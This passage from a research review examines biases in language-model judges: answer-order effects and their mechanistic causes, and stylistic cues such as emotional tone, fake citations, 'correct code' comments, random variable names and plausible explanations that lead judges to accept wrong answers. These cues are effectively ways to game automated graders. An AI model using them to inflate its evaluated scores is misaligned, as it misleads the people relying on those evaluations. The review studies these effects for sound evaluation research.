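Agreement within the other model families was uneven. Claude 3 Opus agreed closely with both Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those two did not agree especially well with each other. The Gemini models agreed little among themselves, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed more with the GPT-4 models. The two large Llama models agreed with each other and with the GPT series, while the 8B version did not. Shi and colleagues conclude that judges group mainly by ability, and that family matters among judges of similar ability.

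Agreement on verdicts is also only indirect evidence of a shared bias, since two accurate judges will agree because both are right. The consistency scores are more direct, and they vary so much within a family that a judge's developer is a poor guide to how an order swap will affect its verdicts. The four Claude judges ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 on MT-Bench and from 0.23 to 0.76 on DevBench.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

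Zheng and colleagues reported position bias in 2023 and suspected that it came from either the training data or the left-to-right design of language models. They left the question open, and later work has tested both explanations.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of other tokens. Two parts of this step depend on order. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so tokens in the second answer can draw on the first answer, but not the reverse. A position encoding gives the model each token's position. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), tends to weaken the link between tokens as the distance between them grows. This should help the second answer, which is nearer to where the judge writes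 its verdict.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a causal mask by itself favours early tokens, more strongly with each layer. Suppose, for example, that each of three tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each token. But half of the second token's content now comes from the first, so after two layers the shares in the third token are 61%, 28% and 11%. After three layers they are 79%, 18% and 4%, and the first token's share approaches 100% as more layers are added.

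The proof covers a simplified, attention-only network, and the first token of a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, not to either answer. Only the direction of the effect, which favours earlier text, carries over to judging, and position encodings such as RoPE counter it by favouring later text. Wu and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off between the two.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested the two causes by changing them inside working judges. Their method, PINE, lets the two answers attend to each other, while each word within an answer still attends only to the words before it in that answer. It then assigns the answers new positions based on how strongly the model's attention links them. Wang and colleagues prove that the verdict cannot depend on the original order, because no step uses it.

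Without PINE, the 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model picked the better answer in 87.2% of RewardBench pairs when that answer came first and 75.7% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 82.9% in either order. PINE roughly doubled the running time and needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial judges don't have.

The experiment establishes that answer order affects the verdict through the mask and the position encoding, but it does not explain why a judge favours one side. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model picked the better answer in 29.5% of pairs when that answer came first and 76.6% when it came second, so it favoured the second answer, whereas the larger model in the same series favoured the first. Wang and colleagues also ran two judges with the position encoding intact but attention between the answers cut. If RoPE simply favoured nearby text, both judges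 should have picked the better answer more often when it came second. Llama 3 8B did so, at 65.8% when it came second against 56.3% when it came first, but Qwen 1.5 7B scored 52.2% when it came second and 61.3% when it came first.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports a separate intervention, in which changing the causal mask in early layers shifted attention in later ones. The paper traces position bias partly to components of the model's internal state whose values rise or fall steadily along the text. The experiment tested retrieval of one value from a list of 50, so the finding may not extend to judging.

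Training also has a large effect. Feng and colleagues compared models trained further for judging with the models they started from. On pairs of answers from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B gave conflicting verdicts 81.5% of the time. With three possible verdicts, a judge that ignored order could conflict on at most two thirds of pairs, so noise alone cannot explain this rate. M-Prometheus-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, conflicted on 52.8%. Training can also increase conflicts. JudgeLRM-3B conflicted on 75.7% of pairs, up from 68.7% for its starting model. *JudgeLM* (2023) found that its own judge still clearly favoured the first answer after being trained for judging.

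The best-controlled evidence on how training data affects position bias comes from research on search models rather than judges. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained eight kinds of search model on data that controlled the position of the relevant text, and found that the data determined the direction of the bias. The equivalent test for a judge would train one copy of a model on comparisons where the better answer usually came first, and another copy on comparisons where it usually came second.

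A network's design still matters when the training task is the same. In *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a network that worked from left to right learned to recall lists starting with the first item, while one that read the whole list in both directions started anywhere. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) argues that a preference for early text in transformers must come from the data or the task, on the premise that transformers get information about order only from their position encodings. The proof by Wu and colleagues contradicts this premise, because the causal mask alone introduces an order.

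The mask and the encoding therefore make order effects possible, and training probably decides their size and direction. Both belong to the judge.

### When the preferred side changes

The main objection to blaming the judge is that a judge often has no fixed preference for the first or second answer. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured the second answer on MT-Bench (0.30) and very slightly favoured the first on DevBench (−0.05), while GPT-4 went from 0.02 on MT-Bench to −0.13 on DevBench. If the bias came only from the judge, we would expect it to be the same on every benchmark.

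The size of an order effect can depend on the prompt as much as on the question. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when judges ranked a whole list directly, and the least when they worked through an intermediate step. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested multiple-choice questions with the correct option in each of the four positions. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by 1.6 points across positions when the prompt had no worked examples and by 10.1 points when it had five.

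Similar answers also make every judge less consistent. In tests by Feng and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's conflict rate rose from 7.2% to 25.0% when all six answers came from one model. That is close to the 27.9% that Claude 3 Haiku, the worst of the thirteen judges, scored on the easier pairs.

Those who blame the judge reply that a task only reveals a sensitivity to order that the judge already has. Let d be how much better the first answer seems to the judge, and b the judge's lean toward whatever comes first. The judge picks the first answer when d + b is above zero. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of d but not of b, so the verdicts conflict when b is larger than d in size. A judge with a lean of 0.3 is consistent when the gap between the answers is 0.5 but not when it is 0.2, while a judge with a lean of 0.1 is consistent in both cases. If a judge has no lean, only noise can make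 its verdicts conflict, however close the answers are. PINE is a real example of such a judge, and it gives the same verdict in both orders on every task.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a possible reason why position bias appears on close pairs. When forced to choose between outcomes they valued almost equally, language models tended to pick the same position every time, as if to express "no preference". Averaging over both orders gave a better model of their preferences. If LLM judges do the same, an order effect on a close pair may result from the lack of a tie option rather than a failure to read the answers, though the model's own habit still determines which position it picks.

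Within a single benchmark, the side a judge favours depends far more on the judge than on the task. In the regressions by Shi and colleagues, leaving out the judge raises the unexplained variation in fairness by 46% on MT-Bench and 135% on DevBench, while leaving out the task raises it by 7% and 2%. Similarly, *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that models differ in the positions they prefer in multiple-choice tests, and that the language or source of the questions does not explain this.

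The larger reversals occur between benchmarks, which differed in more than their questions. Only one of the two allowed ties, and the candidates faced different opponents. The regressions also had no term for a judge whose lean varies by task, as the objection describes. The reply is therefore right to attribute the sensitivity to the judge, but an evaluator cannot measure b once and subtract it as a constant. An evaluator who had measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MT-Bench would have found almost no lean to correct and missed its lean on DevBench.

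## The case for blaming the answers: style rewarded over correctness

Apart from the order of the answers, most cues that can sway a judge are part of the answers themselves. A wrong answer may sound certain, cite a book or include a fluent explanation. If these features sway many different judges, replacing one judge with another will not remove the advantage. On this view, the bias arises in the answers, and a candidate's score partly measures its writing style.

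A simple formula captures the position. Suppose judge j picks answer X over answer Y when

ΔQ + βⱼ · ΔZ > 0.

Here ΔQ is how much better X is than Y, ΔZ is how much more of the cue is in X than in Y, and βⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to the cue. If X is worse by 0.2 and contains one more unit of the cue, every judge with βⱼ above 0.2 picks X. Replacing such a judge helps only if the new one responds less strongly or in the opposite direction. The case for blaming the answers is therefore strongest for cues that push most judges the same way, strongly enough to outweigh a real difference in quality.

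The made-up answers below illustrate the main cues. Each answers whether 91 is prime, which it is not, because 7 × 13 = 91. In the first row, the correct answer has the cue, an emotional tone, because judges tend to mark emotional answers down.

| Cue | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | "I'm heartbroken to report that 91 isn't prime." | "91 is prime." |
| Stated confidence | "I think 91 isn't prime, since 7 divides it." | "91 is undoubtedly prime." |
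| Citation | "No, 91 = 7 × 13." | "Yes (Harlow, *Tables of Primes*, 1987, p. 12)." |
| Needless detail | "No, 7 divides it." | "Yes, 91, or 1011011 in binary, is prime." |
| Explanation | "No." | "Yes. It is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't a multiple of 3, so nothing divides it." |
| Code comment | A program that tries every possible divisor | A program that tries only 2, 3 and 5, under the comment "correct code" |
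| Variable names | The full program, with the divisor named "divisor" | The faulty program, with the divisor named "qhzvkwtr" |

### How much of a verdict is style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each candidate's answers to 500 questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. They changed the instructions so that the judge also gave separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, without saying how much each should count. Across four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, the average correlation between candidates' scores on each criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

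These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A correlation of 0.88 does not show that the judges ignored correctness. The same judge also gives both the style score and the overall verdict, so its overall preference may influence its style score. The correlation of 0.999 fits this explanation well, since separate measurements rarely agree so closely. Feuer and colleagues also caution that the five criteria are not independent.

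Their second experiment avoids the problem by editing the answers of their highest-scoring fine-tuned model. For each test, they made the same kind of change to every answer and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. The model's score fell by 8% when they made the wording repetitive, 13% when they changed one important fact in every answer, 63% when they compressed the answers, and 96% when they made the tone sarcastic. At these rates, a model with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with a factual error in every answer, and to below 2 with a sarcastic tone.

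The edits differ in extent as well as in kind. Sarcasm runs through the whole answer, but the error appears in only one place, so the judge may have missed it. Under Zhou and colleagues' distinction, missing a false statement is a judging error, not a bias. The effect on a leaderboard is the same either way, since a candidate loses almost everything for an unpleasant tone but little for being wrong.

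Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to test whether judge scores correspond to anything measurable. It combines 152,380 items from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into three measures: world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to compare versions of the open model Llama 3 8B that were trained differently. The table gives results for three sets of training data, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write the kind of answer raters prefer.

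| Training data | Preference training | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Before | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu | After | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | Before | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | After | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | Before | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | After | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

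Preference training raised all three judge scores while knowledge fell. A more damaging result is that, after preference training, the Magpie model's judge score is more than three times the Tulu model's, even though the Tulu model is better on all three measures. Feuer and colleagues attribute this to long, didactic and blandly polite replies, which can score well without answering the question.

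Their abstract goes further and claims that judge preferences do not correlate with knowledge, safety or instruction following. The evidence for that is weaker. Safety rose along with the judge score in all three cases above, and instruction following rose in two. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to almost 0.9. The human votes also correlated at only 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, so people probably share some of the preferences that make judges' scores differ from those test results.

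When Feuer and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen Arena-Hard questions with ones from popular non-technical internet forums, the ranking hardly changed. This is also consistent with the view that a candidate's advantage carries over from question to question. However, they tested only one judge benchmark and warn against assuming that others behave the same way.

### Tone, confidence, citations and detail

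In CALM, Ye and colleagues tested single cues on a wider range of judges. They had a language model add a cue to an answer without changing its correctness, then compared the judge's verdicts before and after. For emotional tone, they used 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with a better and a worse answer written by GPT-4 Turbo. For fake citations, they used 150 pairs from public preference data. They also sent the unchanged prompts twice, so the table can show how much more often each judge changed its verdict when a cue was added than when the same prompt was repeated.

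| Judge | Excess, emotional tone | Excess, fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| GLM-4 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Emotional tone had a large effect on all six judges, generally in the same direction. Accuracy usually fell when the better answer was made emotional and rose when the worse one was. A cheerful tone had the smallest effect and a fearful one the largest. Ye and colleagues remark that biases were stronger on the preference data, where the answers were closer in quality, but the effect of tone is the largest in the table and comes from the mathematics and science questions. Tone evidently affects judgments even when one answer is clearly better.

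Fake citations are a weaker example of a preference that judges share. GPT-4 Turbo barely reacted to them, and invented books and quotations swayed judges more than invented web addresses did. The newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked fake citations down, so inventing sources could raise a candidate's score under one judge and lower it under another.

JudgeBiasBench covers more judges and also tests stated confidence and needless detail. For each of its twelve bias types, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 answer pairs with human preference labels. For the stylistic cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the cue from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where its verdict matched the human label, which left 291 to 397 pairs for each stylistic cue.

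Their bias rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue is present:

bias rate = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before).

Counting only initially correct verdicts excludes pairs that the judge could not assess even without the cue. The overall bias rate is 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates are averages across all twelve types, including length, formatting, answer order, claims about popularity, and gender and race, so the table also gives separate rates for the cues that concern tone and content.

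| Judge | Fake citation | Confidence | Emotional tone | Needless detail | Agreeing with the user | All twelve types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 35.3% | 22.3% | 45.5% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 17.7% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 11.8% |
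| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 8.1% | 10.2% |

All 18 judges in the full study lost some correct verdicts to every cue they faced. Seven of them are reward models, which score each answer alone, and in all seven the better answer's average lead shrank after the cues were added. In one of the most robust reward models, the lead fell from 4.36 to 4.01, a drop that would often leave the verdict unchanged. This consistency suggests that the cues pull different judges in the same direction.

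The bias rate can mislead because it does not account for verdicts that would change if the judge were simply asked again, and it ignores wrong verdicts that become right. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias rate is three and a half times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its loss of accuracy is ten times as large.

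A judge can also react strongly to emotion and still have a low rate, because JudgeBiasBench adds emotion only to the worse answer, where disliking it doesn't cause wrong verdicts. This may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate for tone is only 5.5%, although tone changed about a third of Claude 3.5's verdicts in CALM.

In these results, the answers are partly to blame when they sound confident or include needless detail, because each of these cues overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts. But the size of the effect varied widely between judges. Needless detail overturned 1.4% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts and 68.6% of those of Prometheus 7B, an open model trained specifically for judging.

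### Whether a rewrite changes only the style

A rewrite may change an answer's clarity as well as its style. Removing details can make a good answer less useful, and filling it with "perhaps" may make it harder to follow. A judge that then prefers the other answer could be responding to quality rather than style.

The filter in JudgeBiasBench gives only partial protection. It removes pairs in which, in Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment, the rewriting made the worse answer overtake the better one, but it keeps pairs in which the rewriting only narrowed the gap. If the better answer led by three points before the rewriting and by one point after, the pair stays in the test and is easier to get wrong. The filter can also hide bias, because it discards pairs in which the cue biased Gemini's own judgment. It discarded between 21% and 41% of pairs for the five cues in the table, though Gemini may have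 disagreed with the human raters on some of those pairs even before the rewriting.

Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because comments and variable names don't affect what a program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues collected 200 beginner-level competition problems in each of five programming languages for *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2026), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each problem. Judges saw one program at a time, without test cases, and decided whether it was correct. The table shows the share of Python programs that each of four judges accepted before and after the researchers added the comment "correct code" at the top.

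| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The comment made all four judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect programs. Overall accuracy fell by about two points for GPT-4o and Gemini but rose by about two for Claude and about four for Llama, which had rejected half of the correct programs without the comment. A test that reported only accuracy would therefore make a worthless comment look helpful to Claude and Llama.

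The results for variable names answer the clarity objection more directly. Moon and colleagues replaced the names with random 24-letter strings, which makes a program harder to read. If judges were reacting to the loss of clarity, they should have accepted fewer programs, but in 80% of cases they accepted more. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs rose from 36.5% to 48.2%, the same increase as with the comment. The effect appeared with random names as short as two letters and grew with their length.

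A comment crediting the program to an expert had little effect on acceptance and sometimes lowered it, but a comment crediting it to a beginner lowered acceptance in 95% of cases. Comments that misdescribed the task had a larger effect, cutting GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. When eight were added, Gemini accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs, but the programs were also more than five times as long, so length may explain the result.

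### Fluent explanations for wrong answers

An explanation is harder to classify than a comment. It usually makes an answer better, and a sound explanation gives the judge a reason to believe the conclusion. An explanation becomes a cue when the judge only has to decide whether the conclusion is correct and can check that independently.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up this situation with questions about images. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question and a short answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 right answers about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations, and each answer stayed fixed while its explanation varied.

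When answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong ones and 23.3% of the right ones. With an ordinary justification, those rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation got it accepted in 36% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for generic filler text.

Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept. If R₁ is the share of wrong answers rejected and R₂ the share of right answers rejected,

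d′ = z(R₁) − z(R₂) and c = ½ · [z(R₁) + z(R₂)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to accept. The average rates above give d′ = 0.54 and c = −0.46 without an explanation, and d′ = 0.61 and c = −0.84 with one. Cai and colleagues calculated both quantities for each judge and found the same pattern, a clear shift towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges and no clear change in discrimination on average.

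An explanation made judges less likely to reject a wrong answer only when it supported that particular answer. Generic filler made rejection slightly more likely, and an explanation borrowed from another question made it much more likely, so length alone cannot explain the effect. Deliberately persuasive arguments, which used 41 rhetorical techniques ranging from threats to dense information, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on average, about the same as a plain justification.

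If explanations make a judge accept more answers overall, the ranking is not harmed when every candidate explains its answers, because all their scores rise. But if only some candidates do, they move up without being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two exceptions to the pattern. They rejected at least as many wrong answers when the answers came with explanations as when they did not, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images.

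In *MM-JudgeBias*, 26 judges scored an answer from 1 to 10 with its question and image, then scored it again with an empty question and a black image. The second score should be 1, since nothing is left to check the answer against. On average, GPT-5.1's scores fell only 20% of the way to 1, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell 99%. At those rates, an answer that first scored 9 would end at 7.4 with GPT-5.1 and about 1.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. Some judges give most of their credit to the text of an answer, but the gap between these two suggests that the effect also depends on the judge.

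### What the judge's activations contain

A judge that picks a polished wrong answer may fail to detect the error, or it may detect the error and still give the wrong verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tried to distinguish these cases using 50 open-weight judges and LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer tends to look better. Averaged over both answer orders, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Accuracy was below 50% for 72% of the judges, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easier pairs.

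They then trained a probe for each judge. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. Training the probe doesn't change the judge. The probes matched the human labels 84.6% of the time.

Surface features such as length explain much of that figure. Always picking the shorter answer in this set is right about 80% of the time, so a probe could do well by learning length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, covering length, position, formatting and certain kinds of wording, then retrained the probes. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% of probes trained on shuffled labels. Surface features they did not measure could account for some of the remaining accuracy.

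This result gives some support to those who blame the judge. The judge's activations held information that separated better answers from worse ones, so the answers did not completely conceal their faults, but the verdict did not reflect that information. In 41 of the judges, the researchers also changed verdicts by editing activations as the model ran. When they removed the part that carried length, the measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11. Researchers can therefore find the sensitivity βⱼ inside the judge and alter it.

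However, the probe was trained on labelled pairs of the same adversarial kind, so it could learn that appearances were misleading there, while the judge had only its instructions. Mukherjee and Sitaram also caution that the judge did not necessarily use the information a probe can extract. Removing the length component did not bring the verdicts any closer to the human labels, so sensitivity to length cannot be the whole reason for the errors.

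The probe's advantage also depends on the answers. A simpler version of the probe beat the order-averaged verdict by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, where length strongly predicts the label. On four benchmarks where it does not, the two methods scored within two points of each other. Reading the activations also didn't help when judges scored single answers against a rubric. The activations therefore contain the most usable information missing from the judges' wrong verdicts when the answers contain a strong misleading cue.

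The probe result moves part of the blame back to the judge, but the bias still isn't judge-level in the practical sense, because replacing the judge would probably not remove it. The 50 judges came from 21 model families, and most of them failed on the same kind of pair. Removing the misleading cue from the answers would take away what the judges were responding to. Fake citations are different because some judges reward them and others penalise them, so the choice of judge determines which candidate benefits.

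## The case for blaming the task: close pairs, missing references and unclear criteria

If two answers are equally good, if the judge cannot tell which is right, or if the instructions don't make clear what counts as good, order, length or tone may be the only difference on which the judge can base its verdict. On this view, the bias arises in the task, so the same judge should respond much less to these cues when it has a correct answer to compare against or a more precise criterion.

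The formula used earlier for candidate-level bias needs one more term to express this. A judge picks answer X over answer Y when

a · ΔQ + β · ΔZ > 0.

As before, ΔQ and ΔZ are X's lead in quality and in the cue, and β is the judge's sensitivity to the cue. The new term a is the fraction of the real difference in quality that the judge can detect on this task. Suppose X is better by 0.5, and Y contains a cue worth 0.2. If a is 1, X wins by 0.3. If a is 0.3, the judge detects a difference of only 0.15 and picks Y, although neither the answers nor the judge's sensitivity to the cue has changed.

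### Close pairs

The main evidence on close pairs comes from Shi and colleagues, who examined how judges' consistency relates to the quality gap between the answers. For pairs, this gap is the distance of a candidate's win rate from ½. For p candidates it is |W − 1/p|, where the win rate W counts each tie or conflicting verdict as 1/p of a win. With three candidates, a candidate with 18 consistent wins and six ties or conflicts in 30 comparisons has W = (18 + 6/3)/30 = 2/3 and a gap of 1/3.

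Position consistency rose with this gap for every judge, on both benchmarks and in lists of three answers. Fairness varied less regularly with the gap. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured one position less as it widened, while the position preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed about the same.

This link is partly circular, since conflicting verdicts shrink the gap. For pairs without ties, the gap equals

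PC · |w − ½|,

where PC is the position consistency and w is the candidate's share of the consistent verdicts. If two judges each give a candidate 80% of their consistent verdicts, but one is consistent on 90% of pairs and the other on 50%, the gaps are 0.27 and 0.15. The judges agree about the candidate's quality, yet the less consistent one appears to have faced a closer contest.

Small samples can also make the gap rise with consistency when no answer is better than any other. The published AIC values for MT-Bench are consistent with 3,360 data points, one for each combination of 14 judges, 30 candidates and eight categories, so each gap is calculated from one judge's verdicts on ten questions. If all the answers were equally good and the winner of each consistent verdict were random, a judge that was consistent on all ten questions would show an average gap of 0.12, and one that was consistent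 on four would show 0.075.

The calculation does not account for everything, however, because judgments of close pairs need not be inconsistent. A candidate that consistently wins five comparisons and consistently loses five has a gap of zero and perfect consistency. The tests by Feng and colleagues also avoid the circularity, and in them judges became less consistent when all the answers came from one model. Close pairs make judges more sensitive to order, but the data from Shi and colleagues cannot show by how much.

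At least 12 of the 15 judges gave the same verdict on more than half of MT-Bench's comparisons, and eight or more departed from the most common verdict on fewer than 2%. Shi and colleagues describe the hardest items as those where judges often disagree, win rates are close and most judges show position bias.

### Cues on easy and hard code

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) takes its difficulty labels from a code benchmark, CodeJudgeBench, rather than from the verdicts it tests. The benchmark labels an item easy, medium or hard according to the share of strong judges that pick its correct answer. The study used 5,352 pairs from the benchmark, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a task of writing code, repairing it or writing a unit test.

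Zhao and colleagues added a task-level cue to the judge's instructions, a note describing the first answer as, for example, a refined revision. They left the code unchanged and placed the correct answer either first or second. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on code repair.

| Note about the first answer | Easy, first is correct | Easy, second is correct | Hard, first is correct | Hard, second is correct |
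|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 96.2% | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| Refined revision | 97.6% | 94.0% | 61.6% | 36.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 96.8% | 94.1% | 61.0% | 41.3% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 96.9% | 93.4% | 49.5% | 42.7% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 92.9% | 94.4% | 34.7% | 56.5% |
| Long and detailed | 93.9% | 94.3% | 36.9% | 60.2% |

The "refined" note changes accuracy by two or three points on easy items and by about 18 on hard ones. It raises accuracy when the first answer is correct and lowers it by almost the same amount when the second is, so it draws the judge towards the first answer without improving its judgement. The formatting and length notes draw the judge towards the second answer. Accuracy on easy items had plenty of room to fall, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why it changed so little.

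These figures cover only the roughly 44% of prompts for which Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict. Those prompts may have differed from one note to the next, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B shows what happens when nearly every item is too hard for a judge. It answered about 99% of prompts, but its accuracy on unit tests, averaged over both answer orders, was 50.2%, no better than chance, and it repeated its own verdict only 50% of the time. With a note that the first answer had a confident tone, its average accuracy was 50.1%, but it repeated itself 81% of the time and picked the first answer in about 88% of cases, whichever answer was correct. A coin weighted to pick the first answer 88% of the time would repeat itself 79% of the time, so the judge behaved almost as if it had not read the code.

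Zhao and colleagues write that such effects can alter relative model rankings, meaning rankings of the judges, since the study doesn't rank the models that wrote the code. With the correct answer first and no note, Qwen3-4B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation by 67.5% to 61.0%. With the confident-tone note, it loses by 76.4% to 92.6%. But averaged over both orders, Qwen3-4B stays about 20 points ahead with or without the note, so the reversal appears only when the note always favours the correct answer.

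The study also reports results for a GPT model, but these cannot count as separate evidence. In 116 of the 132 accuracy figures with a note, GPT's change from its accuracy without a note matches Qwen3-4B's change to the hundredth of a point. The other 16 figures are all exactly 97.50%, and in each case adding Qwen3-4B's change to GPT's accuracy without a note would have given a higher number. Two judges would not produce this pattern independently. Until someone explains or corrects the figures, the study's evidence that hard items magnify cues comes only from the small open judges.

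### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge may also lack the knowledge to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose a question asks what £1,000 becomes after two years at 5% annual compound interest. The correct answer is £1,102.50. One candidate gives only that figure, and another gives £1,100 with a tidy explanation. A judge that works out £1,100 itself will prefer the wrong answer, and a judge that is unsure has little besides the explanation on which to base its choice.

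*No Free Labels* (2025) examined this problem with finance questions written by professionals and difficult questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Expert-written references removed most of this weakness.

In the MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues found that the answers GPT-4 was judging could mislead it even when it solved the same question correctly on its own. With the default prompt, it misjudged 14 of 20 mathematical comparisons. When they had it write its own solution first and then supplied that solution as the reference, it misjudged only three. This method works only if the judge's own solution is right.

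Judges do much better on difficult material when they have a verified answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges assessed whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields. With the verified answer in the prompt, their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

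Lowering the reasoning effort barely changed accuracy, which was 96.4% against 96.5% at the default level. This makes sense if the reference turned the task from solving a problem into comparing two answers. The measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high because the correct labels came partly from the judges. When at least 90% of the designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, and settled only the other 47 items by hand. A mistake made by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct.

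A reference can also do harm. If the reference for the interest question were £1,100, a judge that relied on it would reject the right answer and accept the wrong one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a related effect in scoring from 1 to 5, where the prompt included a sample answer and its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 judges tended to give a similar score to the answer they were judging. A sample answer with full marks did not shift scores in the same way, and it led to the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores.

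### Comparing answers or scoring them alone

The judgement format affects how easily a cue can decide the outcome. Suppose two answers both deserve 7 out of 10, but the judge favours one by 0.2 points because of its confident tone. That answer wins a pairwise comparison without ties. If the judge instead scores each answer separately in whole numbers, both probably receive 7.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to answers and found that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. They conclude that pairwise judging is easier to manipulate.

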